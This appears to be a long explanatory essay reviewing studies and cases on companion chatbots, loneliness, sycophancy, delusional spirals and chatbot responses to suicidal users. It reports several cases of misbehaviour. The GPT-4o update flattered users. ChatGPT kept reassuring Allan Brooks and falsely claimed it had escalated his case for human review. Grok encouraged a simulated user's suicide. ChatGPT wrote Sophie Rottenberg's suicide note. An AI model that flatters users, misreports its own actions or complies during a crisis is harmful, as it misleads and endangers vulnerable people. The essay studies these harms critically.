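The most striking result of another four-week trial is easy to misread because it does not come from random assignment. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups, each combining one form of chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice) with one kind of topic (personal, impersonal or free choice). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

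The differences between the groups were very small. People who used either the expressive or the neutral voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. Those who had to discuss personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but also less dependent. Comparing the two voices comes closest to testing warmth, and their results barely differed.

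Even these comparisons are less reliable than they appear, because the analysis adjusts for how long people talked, which the form of the chatbot changed. People talked for 4.4 minutes a day by text and 6.2 with the expressive voice. Adjusting for something the treatment changed can create a difference between groups or hide one.

Participants who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. But they chose how long to spend, and their daily averages ranged from one minute to nearly 28. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week would probably have talked to the chatbot more and felt lonelier, even if the chatbot had no effect on them. Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start of the study, but that can't correct for events during the month.

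Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole sample. Fang and colleagues point out that the study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

### Compared with what?

Whether a chatbot relieves loneliness depends on what it replaces and when researchers measure the effect. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found in an experiment that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. The Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that De Freitas, one of the researchers, had first tried a caring chatbot of his own for 15 minutes a day and felt better. "You feel the chatbot understands where you're coming from," he told the magazine.

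A longer trial had a less favourable result. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another new student chosen at random, some chatted with an AI "friend" designed to be as supportive as possible, and some wrote one sentence in a journal. The chatbot did no better than the journal at reducing loneliness, which fell only among those who texted another student, by about nine percent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

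Both findings can be true, because a conversation may lift someone's mood for the evening without making them any less lonely two weeks later. The psychologist Nicholas Epley told Fortune (2026) that talking to a chatbot doesn't give people the sense of being known by someone else, because "in the end, there's nothing there". A more practical explanation is that a fellow student, unlike a chatbot, can become a friend, suggest lunch, or say hello in a lecture.

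That explanation limits how far the result applies. New students live among thousands of people their own age who are also looking for friends. A housebound man of eighty may have nobody to text, and his realistic alternative to a chatbot is television. The trial suggests a chatbot wouldn't give him much lasting relief, but it gives no reason to think he would be worse off with it.

Research described in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) suggests that AI companions can improve a user's mental health while harming their relationships with other people. A single wellbeing score would average the two effects and might show no change.

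### Which comes first?

Surveys of people who already use companion chatbots cover much heavier and more intimate use than the trials do. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a service where people talk to fictional characters, and collected chat histories from 237 of them. Participants with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use the service mainly for companionship and more willing to tell it personal things. People who used it mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing than other users, especially if they used it intensively or disclosed a lot.

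However, heavier chatbot use overall was associated with higher wellbeing, so any problem would lie in what people use the chatbot for. Only 12% of participants named companionship as their main purpose, though 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". When Zhang and colleagues used those descriptions to identify companionship users, this group still had lower wellbeing, but how intensely they used the chatbot and how much they disclosed to it no longer made a significant difference.

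Zhang and colleagues also used the survey to test whether chatbots compensate for a lack of friends. If they did, companionship use should be linked to better outcomes among people with few close contacts than among people with many. The researchers found no sign of this, and their data favoured a model without this benefit by about 6.5 to 1.

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots such as Replika and Snapchat's My AI. Users with longer sessions were slightly lonelier (a correlation of 0.10), but the link was no longer significant once the analysis included personality, social network and problematic use. A tendency towards negative emotions and a small social network predicted loneliness much better. Liu and colleagues also sorted the users into seven types. Two types scored similarly high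 for problematic use, but one was lonely, while the other was less lonely than average and reported that chatbots had improved their dealings with people. Although the types overlap a good deal and are better read as descriptions than as distinct kinds of people, they show why heavy use alone is a poor warning sign.

Neither survey can show what caused what. Suppose a man whose marriage has just ended talks to a chatbot for an hour every night. A survey would record a lonely man who uses a chatbot heavily. The divorce may have caused both the loneliness and the chatting. The chatbot may be keeping him from calling his brother, or it may be the reason he isn't lonelier still. His answers would be the same in all three cases. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* (Shen, Liu and Yan, 2026) has the same limitation. Socially anxious users in China relied more on chatbots, though a little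 less so if they had good support from friends and family, but the paper states that a single survey can't establish the direction of causation.

Surveying the same people repeatedly can show which change came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more emotional isolation, which was measured with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected later. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn calls the idea that lonely people turn to AI intuitive, and the possibility that AI makes them lonelier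 more surprising and important.

That surprising part rests on weaker evidence. It depends on one survey question and disappeared with the measure that Folk and Dunn consider more stable. They describe their analysis as exploratory and urge caution. According to PsyPost, only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, and the people who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed. Chatbot use could also precede loneliness without causing it. For example, a break-up in March could lead to both more chatbot use in April and deeper loneliness in July.

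To account for such differences, researchers at Aalto University tried matching Reddit users who had started using AI companions with similar people who had not, then compared how each group's posts changed. The companion users wrote more about other people and expressed grief more openly, but their posts also contained more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Matching can only account for differences the researchers can observe, so it would miss a bereavement that nobody mentioned online.

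Random assignment is the only design that removes this problem, because it doesn't depend on how lonely people are. The trials described above used it to vary warmth or the kind of companionship, but they lasted only a few weeks and most participants were not isolated. Researchers couldn't ethically assign isolated people to a year of chatbot companionship, but they could recruit people who already use companions heavily and ask a random half to cut down. If that half became less lonely, the chatbots had been contributing to their loneliness, and if they became lonelier, the chatbots had been helping. Sudden product changes offer a rougher version of the same test, since users don't choose when a company withdraws or alters a model.

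### Friendliness without limits

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes eighteen traits that might do harm, four of them in detail. The paper counts any AI system that provides companionship as a companion, whatever its designers intended, so a general assistant can qualify. For each of the four main traits, the researchers trace possible causes, such as commercial incentives or training for engagement, and possible harms, such as lost autonomy or poorer relationships. By their definition, a companion harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been with no companion or with a more responsibly designed one.

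The four main traits are:

- **No natural endpoint.** People move away, drift apart or die, but a chatbot can go on forever. Some Replika users have described guilt at the thought of abandoning theirs.
- **Vulnerability to being discontinued.** A company can withdraw a product that people have bonded with. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's main interface, some users mourned it.
- **High attachment anxiety.** Some companions act needy or jealous, for instance by making users feel guilty when they say goodbye.
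- **A tendency to make users protective.** The user comes to feel responsible for the companion's welfare.

An ordinary assistant shouldn't show jealousy, and its developer can train it not to. Unconditional amiability, which Knox and colleagues discuss more briefly, is harder to avoid because it is close to what developers want. An assistant with this trait always likes the user and never shows anger, contempt or disgust. The trait is different from sycophancy, because the assistant can correct a user's facts and refuse a harmful request while remaining friendly. Knox and colleagues argue that it could do harm even then. A person who is cruel to a friend sees that the friend is hurt, and may apologise and behave better next time. If an assistant responds to cruelty as cheerfully as it does to kindness, the user misses that lesson and may become less patient with people who do take offence.

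The argument is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it. Knox and colleagues present their causal claims as hypotheses, which they identified using science fiction as well as real incidents. Kirk and colleagues' trial supports the general idea that a model's manner can build attachment, but it did not measure how participants treated other people or how well they tolerated disagreement. A trial could test this fairly easily by having people work through a dispute with a stranger after a month of using either a model that is always friendly or one that objects to rudeness.

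### Does warmth help people to open up?

The main argument for warmth is that people in trouble will say more to a kind listener. Someone who is too ashamed to tell a doctor about self-harm might never mention it to a cold chatbot but might tell a warm one, which could then encourage them to get help.

People tell chatbots things they find hard to say elsewhere. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) draws on diaries, chats and interviews from 24 people who use AI for emotional support at least weekly. All valued its convenience, and most worried less about privacy or other people's reactions than when they confided in a person. The chatbots' positive, personal language seemed to build trust, but also to make users less likely to keep in mind that they were talking to a machine. In Zhang and colleagues' chat histories, suicidal thoughts came up in 18% of the conversations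 in which users disclosed the most. A chatbot could help in those moments, but a wrong answer could do great damage.

It is less certain that warmth is the reason people open up. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100 on average, and the relationship-seeking models raised it by only about 2.5 points. Privacy, availability and not being judged by a person may explain most of the openness, and a fairly plain assistant offers these too. The trial did not single out people in crisis, for whom a kind tone may matter much more. The argument for warmth also depends on people who confide in a chatbot going on to tell a friend or a doctor, and none of these studies checked whether they did.

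But a cold manner can also do harm. At the end of the trial, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to their model. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other four versions.

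## How does agreement strengthen false beliefs and bad decisions?

An assistant can mislead people by agreeing with them, even in a neutral tone. People treat agreement as evidence, since a suspicion seems more reasonable once a knowledgeable outsider shares it. But when an assistant agrees with almost everybody, its agreement is very weak evidence, and a user who doesn't realise this can become far too confident. In experiments, sycophantic advice made people more certain they were right in a quarrel and less willing to apologise. On more ordinary decisions, AI advice seems to help on balance, even when it flatters. Researchers and clinicians still disagree about whether agreement can cause psychosis.

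### How user and chatbot persuade each other

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, argue that neither the chatbot's faults alone nor the user's alone can explain the reported harms. Their title adapts a psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and keep strengthening it in each other. They call this process between chatbot and user bidirectional belief amplification.

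Chatbots tend to agree with users (sycophancy) and adapt to whatever the conversation already contains. They write fluently and confidently whether or not they are right, and give up correct positions too easily when a user objects. Users tend to give extra weight to information that fits what they already believe (confirmation bias) and to reason towards comfortable conclusions (motivated reasoning). They also tend to see a humanlike mind in the chatbot, so its agreement can feel like a second person's opinion.

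In the paper's example, an employee's team went to lunch without them, and they wonder if this was deliberate. A sycophantic chatbot might reply that it makes sense to feel excluded and that such patterns are worth noticing. The employee, who already half believed this, takes the reply as outside confirmation, then remembers a meeting that nobody mentioned to them and tells the chatbot about it. The chatbot generates each reply from the whole conversation, which now contains two slights and no innocent explanations, so another reply about exclusion fits the text even better than the first one did. The employee and the chatbot now both sound more certain, but the conversation contains no new information about why the team went to lunch.

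A colleague who heard the same story might know that the lunch was a last-minute idea. A user who dislikes a chatbot's answer can also tell it to respond differently, which doesn't work with colleagues.

To test the idea, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played the employee and another played the chatbot. They gave the simulated employees different degrees of paranoia and the chatbot one of six personalities, from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. More paranoia in a chatbot message predicted more in the user's next message (a coefficient of 0.37), and the user's paranoia predicted the chatbot's slightly more strongly (0.45). This is weak evidence about people, because none took part and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. But it suggests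 that a model will drift towards the fears a user expresses. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

They expect the loop to be most dangerous for people with psychosis, who tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, and for isolated people, who have fewer chances to check an idea with someone else. Two of the researchers report similar patterns among patients with emerging psychosis and mania in British clinics.

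### What five yeses are worth

A simple calculation shows why it matters whether a user knows how readily an adviser agrees. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that her neighbour is opening her letters. She asks an honest but imperfect adviser, who says yes 80% of the time when such a suspicion is true and 20% of the time when it is false.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, is easiest to apply to odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Each yes multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4, because a yes is four times as likely if the suspicion is true as if it is false. Five independent yeses multiply them by 4⁵, or 1,024. The odds are then 1,024 to 9, and she is about 99% sure.

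Now suppose the adviser agrees automatically three times in four and gives an honest judgement the rest of the time. The chance of a yes is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 95% if the suspicion is true, and 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 80% if it is false. Each yes should therefore multiply the odds by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. Five yeses multiply the odds by 2.36, which justifies a belief of about 21%.

| Yeses received | Belief if she trusts the adviser | Belief the yeses justify if the adviser agrees regardless three times in four |
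|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 31% | 12% |
| 2 | 64% | 14% |
| 3 | 88% | 16% |
| 4 | 97% | 18% |
| 5 | 99% | 21% |

The woman reads the same five answers in both cases and can't tell from them which adviser she has. If her suspicion is false, an honest adviser would say yes five times in a row only about once in 3,000 attempts, but the agreeable one would do it about once in three. She would need 40 yeses from the agreeable adviser to be justifiably 99% sure. But a no from the agreeable adviser should count for exactly as much as one from an honest adviser, because the agreeable adviser disagrees only when it is judging honestly.

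Even 21% is too high if all five answers come from one chatbot in one conversation. The calculation assumes that the judgements are independent, but a chatbot that has accepted a one-sided story in its first reply will probably build on it in the next four.

### A careful reasoner can still go wrong

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested whether careless thinking could explain false confidence. They used a mathematical model of a user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly.

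A simulated user wants to know whether something is true, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts out 50% sure. In each round she voices an opinion at random, so that if she is 70% sure of something, she says it 70% of the time. The chatbot receives two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic chatbot reports whichever piece best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and makes something up if neither does. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each step. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became at least 99% sure of the falsehood.

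If the user assumes that the chatbot is impartial, each report multiplies her odds on the claim it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Her confidence in a claim rises from 50% to 99% once the reports supporting it outnumber those against it by twelve. With a chatbot that really was impartial, she almost never became that confident in the false claim. The risk rose significantly when only 10% of replies were sycophantic. It reached one in two when all of them were, because the result then depended on which opinion she voiced first. A chatbot that made up random evidence did less damage than one that made up evidence to please her.

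Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. They first restricted the chatbot to true statements, which reduced the number of spirals but didn't end them, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to report. When the user voices the false opinion, each of the round's two pieces of evidence has a 40% chance of supporting it, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. A sycophantic chatbot can therefore report a true but misleading fact in 64% of these rounds, while an impartial one would do so in 40%. A user who takes these facts for a fair sample will drift towards the falsehood, even though everything the chatbot says is true.

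Next they gave the user full knowledge of the chatbot's strategy, and she estimated how sycophantic it was as the conversation went on. Spirals became much rarer, but when 10% to 50% of the replies were sycophantic, they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, she tended to notice the pattern and stop relying on the answers. Selectively chosen facts misled this user more often than invented ones, probably because they are harder to detect.

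The title needs some qualification because the first user reasons perfectly but from a false assumption about the chatbot. Only the informed user shows that someone can understand the problem and still be misled. Both users start at even odds, which is reasonable for a question they know nothing about but very high for a belief such as having found a way to break the internet. Lower starting odds make spirals rarer, though Chandra and colleagues found the same pattern across conditions. Their model also leaves out mood, lost sleep, attachment and illness.

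The user in the model has no other source of information either. Chandra and colleagues treat her performance as an upper limit on how well real people could resist a spiral. That seems right within a single conversation, but a real person can also ask a sister, read a textbook or stop for the night. The model shows that a spiral doesn't require bad reasoning and that accurate facts and warnings may not be enough to prevent one, but it can't be used to estimate how often spirals happen.

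### The update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented failure of this kind in a commercial product was an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

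OpenAI said that several changes had each looked like an improvement but together made the model more sycophantic. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believes that the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes makes sycophancy worse. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

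OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. It later called this the wrong decision. User approval was unlikely to reveal the problem because it had helped to cause it.

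A safety test that checks only whether a model refuses harmful requests would also miss most sycophancy. For example, a model wouldn't normally refuse a user who asks to be told they are a genius. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, tested eight versions of Google's Gemini models across three generations. The 350 prompts were designed to elicit sycophancy in seven ways, such as through bad logic, claims of authority or demands for praise. A Gemini model scored the 8,830 replies from 1 (not sycophantic) to 5. Whether a reply refused or complied explained only 29% of the variation in sycophancy scores.

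Such demands for praise also drew the most sycophantic replies, with an average score of 3.27 when the models had no special instructions, compared with 1.72 for requests for help with something unethical. This is worrying for users whose mania gives them grandiose ideas. Sycophancy rose sharply from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5, and the best Gemini 3.0 model only matched the better of the two 2.0 models.

A single plain instruction to put truth before agreement reduced the average score for demands for praise from 3.27 to 1.28. It usually worked better than a longer procedure that made the model reason through its answer in steps. Keough worked alone and was one of the five people who checked the scores. The others were three relatives and an acquaintance, so the exact numbers deserve caution. Each test covered only one reply, so the audit doesn't show whether the instruction would still work after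 hours of conversation.

### Allan Brooks's three weeks

Allan Brooks, the Canadian recruiter who had asked ChatGPT about pi, talked to it for far longer than any of these tests lasted. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens* reports that Brooks, who was 47, spent 300 hours talking to ChatGPT over 21 days in May 2025, an average of more than 14 hours a day. He came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam and a force-field vest. OpenAI had withdrawn the April update by then, so that version can't be to blame.

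The New York Times reported that Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and that it reassured him each time. Asking was sensible, but he was asking the source of the error. Confirmation from 50 different mathematicians would have been overwhelming evidence, but these reassurances all came from one chatbot, in conversations full of its own earlier praise for the formula, so the later ones added little to the first.

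Longreads (2025) summarises a related explanation from Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic. She said that in long conversations, chatbots can have difficulty recognising that the discussion has become absurd and correcting course. A different chatbot, Google's Gemini, finally helped Brooks, according to Fortune (2025). Gemini had not taken part in the previous three weeks of conversation, so its answer was much closer to an independent opinion.

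With Brooks's permission, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later read the transcripts, which run to more than a million words. Adler (2025) reports in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that ChatGPT told Brooks the world's fate was in his hands and treated signals from his future self as evidence that he couldn't die. It also urged him to warn the US National Security Agency and other government agencies about security flaws. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's side of the conversation, so software could have detected that something was wrong.

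ChatGPT kept telling Brooks what he wanted to hear after he stopped believing in the formula. When he said that OpenAI needed to know what had happened, it replied that it would escalate the conversation for internal review. He asked if that was true, and it assured him that it was. A few hours later, it told him that the case was marked for human review as a serious incident. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't trigger such a review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation.

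Transcripts like these show what the chatbot wrote, which a patient's memory or a relative's account can't reliably do. Researchers have also analysed chat logs containing 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people, many from a support group, who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' own messages, and 69 of their messages expressed suicidal thoughts. Because all 19 people reported harm, the logs can show how such conversations develop but not how many similar conversations end well.

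### Advice about quarrels

Too much agreement from an assistant is more likely to leave people a little too sure of themselves after an argument with their partner than to convince them that they have found a world-changing formula. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 leading models endorse what users have done or plan to do. Across requests for advice, the models did so 49% more often than people. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask if they were in the wrong. Other members had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

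The models rarely told users outright that they were right. Stanford University (2026) describes someone who had pretended to their girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. A model replied that this behaviour, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. Such language sounds like neutral analysis, which may be why participants in the experiments couldn't tell when an AI was being overly agreeable.

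Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with either a sycophantic model that endorsed what they had done or a model that disapproved of it. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The other 1,605 participants imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict and read a single reply. Sycophancy reduced their willingness to make amends two to three times as much, and increased their sense of being in the right one and a half to two times as much, perhaps because people hold less firm views about a stranger's quarrel.

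Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received disapproving advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which could explain part of the difference.

A friendly, humanlike reply and a neutral, machine-like one had the same effect on these judgements if both endorsed the user. Ibrahim and colleagues showed that training a model to be warm can make it agree more, but once a reply agrees, a cooler tone doesn't seem to protect the reader. People who believed an AI had written the reply trusted it less than people who believed a human had, but it influenced them just as much.

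People also rated the sycophantic model's replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and said they were more likely to use it again for similar questions. A company that trained its assistant on such ratings would risk repeating OpenAI's mistake.

The researchers left out a neutral model because people often read neutral replies as approval, and they had no group that received no advice. The gap between the two groups therefore combines the effects of hearing "you were right" and hearing "you were wrong", and it is unclear how much each contributed. The experiments also measured intentions immediately after the advice, so they would have missed any participants who cooled down and apologised the next day.

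How well AI advice compares with human advice depends on what people want from an assistant. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a critic, accepts that any single human standard is imperfect, since users expect an AI to be an adviser, a neutral outsider, an editor and an assistant, and these roles call for different amounts of agreement. Strangers on a forum that exists to judge people are probably harsher than most friends. But a model that sides with the poster in half of the cases that such a forum decided against them is still a poor source of outside perspective.

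### When flattering advice still helps

The best evidence against general alarm comes from two economists, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), whose study *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* did include a group without AI. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary AI model, talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic, or decided without any chat. If sycophancy makes people more extreme, those who leaned in opposite directions should end up further apart after talking to the AI.

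The ordinary model was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet talking to it brought people's decisions 0.22 standard deviations closer together and made them slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected people to move further apart. The likely explanation is that the model still supplied facts and counterarguments that users hadn't considered, and these outweighed the flattery.

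The more sycophantic version, however, brought people together less. Its extra flattery cancelled the benefit of the advice, so its users' decisions were no more or less extreme than those of people who had no advice.

These results are more compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues than they first appear. A model's training can cover a great deal about shares or probabilities that a user doesn't know, but its only information about the user's marriage comes from the user. Someone who presses a button to show which way they lean on an investment also hasn't been angry about it for a month, as someone in a marital conflict might have been. A person in a manic episode who asks about putting their savings into a new company might get useful counterarguments from the same model, but might also argue with it until it agreed. Neither experiment recruited people in such a state.

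The apparent conflict over preferences has a similar explanation. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred a model that endorsed them to one that disapproved. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic model less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one, which was already agreeable. People may want a fair amount of validation but find more than that irritating. If so, market pressure would keep assistants about as agreeable as they are now. That may suit most users but still be too agreeable for someone whose beliefs are becoming delusional.

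### Do chatbots cause psychosis?

Journalists and some researchers use the term "AI psychosis" for cases like Brooks's. McGill University notes that it is not a recognised diagnosis and may be too narrow a term for the many ways a chatbot can affect someone's thinking. The three main views of these cases are that chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, that they bring it on earlier in people who would have become ill anyway, and that they only supply the subject of the delusion, without affecting who falls ill or when.

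Reported cases have accumulated quickly. Chandra and colleagues cite the Human Line Project, which had documented almost 300 cases by late 2025, and news reports that link serious cases to at least 14 deaths. One survivor, Eugene Torres, was an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) describes research led by the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin on 17 cases reported in the press. Some people believed they were having a spiritual awakening or uncovering a hidden truth, some that the AI was sentient or godlike, and some that it loved them. Several had moved from practical use to a consuming fixation, as Torres did.

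One would expect this progression if chatbots cause psychosis, but it would look the same if an illness happened to begin while someone was using a chatbot for work. Having no history of mental illness doesn't show that a chatbot was the cause either, since nobody has had psychosis before their first episode. Talking to a chatbot for more than 14 hours a day could push someone towards mania by depriving them of sleep, or it could be an early symptom of mania. Among so many users, some would have a first episode even without chatbots.

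Chatbots may do more than shape the content of delusions, because they can reply to the user. People with psychosis have long reported personal messages in films and novels, which supports the view that a chatbot may just be the latest subject of delusions. Two Swedish researchers quoted by McGill University object that "books and films do not converse". A man who thinks that a newsreader is sending him signals has to invent the details himself. If he tells a sycophantic chatbot, it may agree, add details and suggest what to do next.

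The dispute may persist partly because the label covers two different problems. Clinicians usually reserve the word "delusion" for a false belief that a person keeps despite strong evidence against it. Brooks gave up his formula with the help of a second chatbot, so he seems more like the misled but rational user in Chandra and colleagues' model than someone with a psychotic illness. Better evidence can correct the beliefs of a user like that, but it may do little for someone whose illness has changed how they weigh evidence and who needs treatment. The available reports rarely contain enough detail to tell the two apart.

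Even if chatbots only shape the content of false beliefs, that can greatly affect safety. Torres might have developed strange beliefs without a chatbot, but he might not have taken more ketamine or left his family. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that clinicians ask patients whether a chatbot has confirmed beliefs that other people questioned, and whether it has ever told them to do anything.

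## When does doing what the user asks become dangerous?

Doing what the user asks becomes dangerous when the request is part of a crisis or a compulsion, because competent help then brings the person closer to harm. An assistant can help someone act on a bad plan without agreeing with it. It may answer a factual question without noticing that the user is in danger, carry out an impulsive plan, or go along with a wish for secrecy. In the most detailed recent test, leading models recognised most suicidal crises and nearly always mentioned a source of human help, but they often left out steps that clinicians consider important. Safeguards seem weaker for eating disorders and other conditions that developers have given less attention.

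### A factual question in a crisis

In 2025 Moore and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, tested chatbots with messages that hinted at suicide without mentioning it. The user reported a painful event and then asked a factual question whose answer could help someone plan a suicide. Moen (2026) reports in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* that OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the models that failed, gave the information to a user who had just lost their job.

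Tourists and students ask the same question every day, so the question alone is no reason to worry. The mention of a lost job makes it more likely that the person asking is in distress. A friend would probably connect the two and ask if the person was all right. A model trained to satisfy requests may treat the lost job as small talk, offer a word of sympathy and then answer the question.

Developers have since replaced the models in that study. In 2026 the company Mpathic tested six major models on suicide and eating disorders. For the suicide test, 50 clinicians designed 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation. Transluce found a similar weakness that summer when it tested practical tasks such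 as farewell notes.

### Plans made in mania

Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder has slept three hours a night for a week. At four in the morning she asks an AI assistant for a resignation letter, then a loan application, then a business plan. These are ordinary tasks, and the assistant does all three well.

Without the assistant, she would have had to wait for office hours or ask a friend to read the letter, and either might have given her time to reconsider. She may recover within weeks, but by then she will have resigned and borrowed the money.

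Refusing to help would be wrong too, since people with bipolar disorder have as much right as anyone to leave a job. A sensible assistant might write the resignation letter, mention the user's lack of sleep, and suggest she show the letter to someone she trusts before sending it. It could be firmer about the loan, which is harder to undo than a draft letter.

The evidence on mania is thin. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking and behaviour. The allegation concerns encouragement more than practical help. A test of psychosis comes closer to addressing practical help. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London had five models talk to a simulated patient, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused to draft a letter based on his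 delusions, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'*. Claude urged him to log off, while xAI's Grok encouraged him to end his life. Models available at the same time can therefore respond to the same user in opposite ways.

### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents, her best friend and her therapist had not known she was suicidal. Months later, the friend looked through Rottenberg's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, as NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts.

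She had mostly used ChatGPT for everyday tasks such as finding recipes, editing cover letters and choosing a name for a puppy. But she had also given it a popular prompt from Reddit that made it play a therapist called Harry. According to WKBW, the prompt included instructions to keep everything private and not to refer her to professionals or other outside help.

ChatGPT only partly followed these instructions. When she told it about her suicidal thoughts, it praised her courage and gave her a six-step plan that recommended a therapist, a list of emergency contacts and 988, the US crisis line. It refused her first two requests to write a suicide note. On the third, it wrote the note she left for her parents.

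Rottenberg's privacy instruction changed little, because ChatGPT then had no way of alerting anyone, but it could have tried to find out why she was hiding her thoughts. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, said that ChatGPT responded to Rottenberg's requests but not necessarily to her state of mind. ChatGPT suggested professional help but didn't explore why she wouldn't tell her own therapist. Whiteside also saw shame in the messages, which ChatGPT didn't recognise or question.

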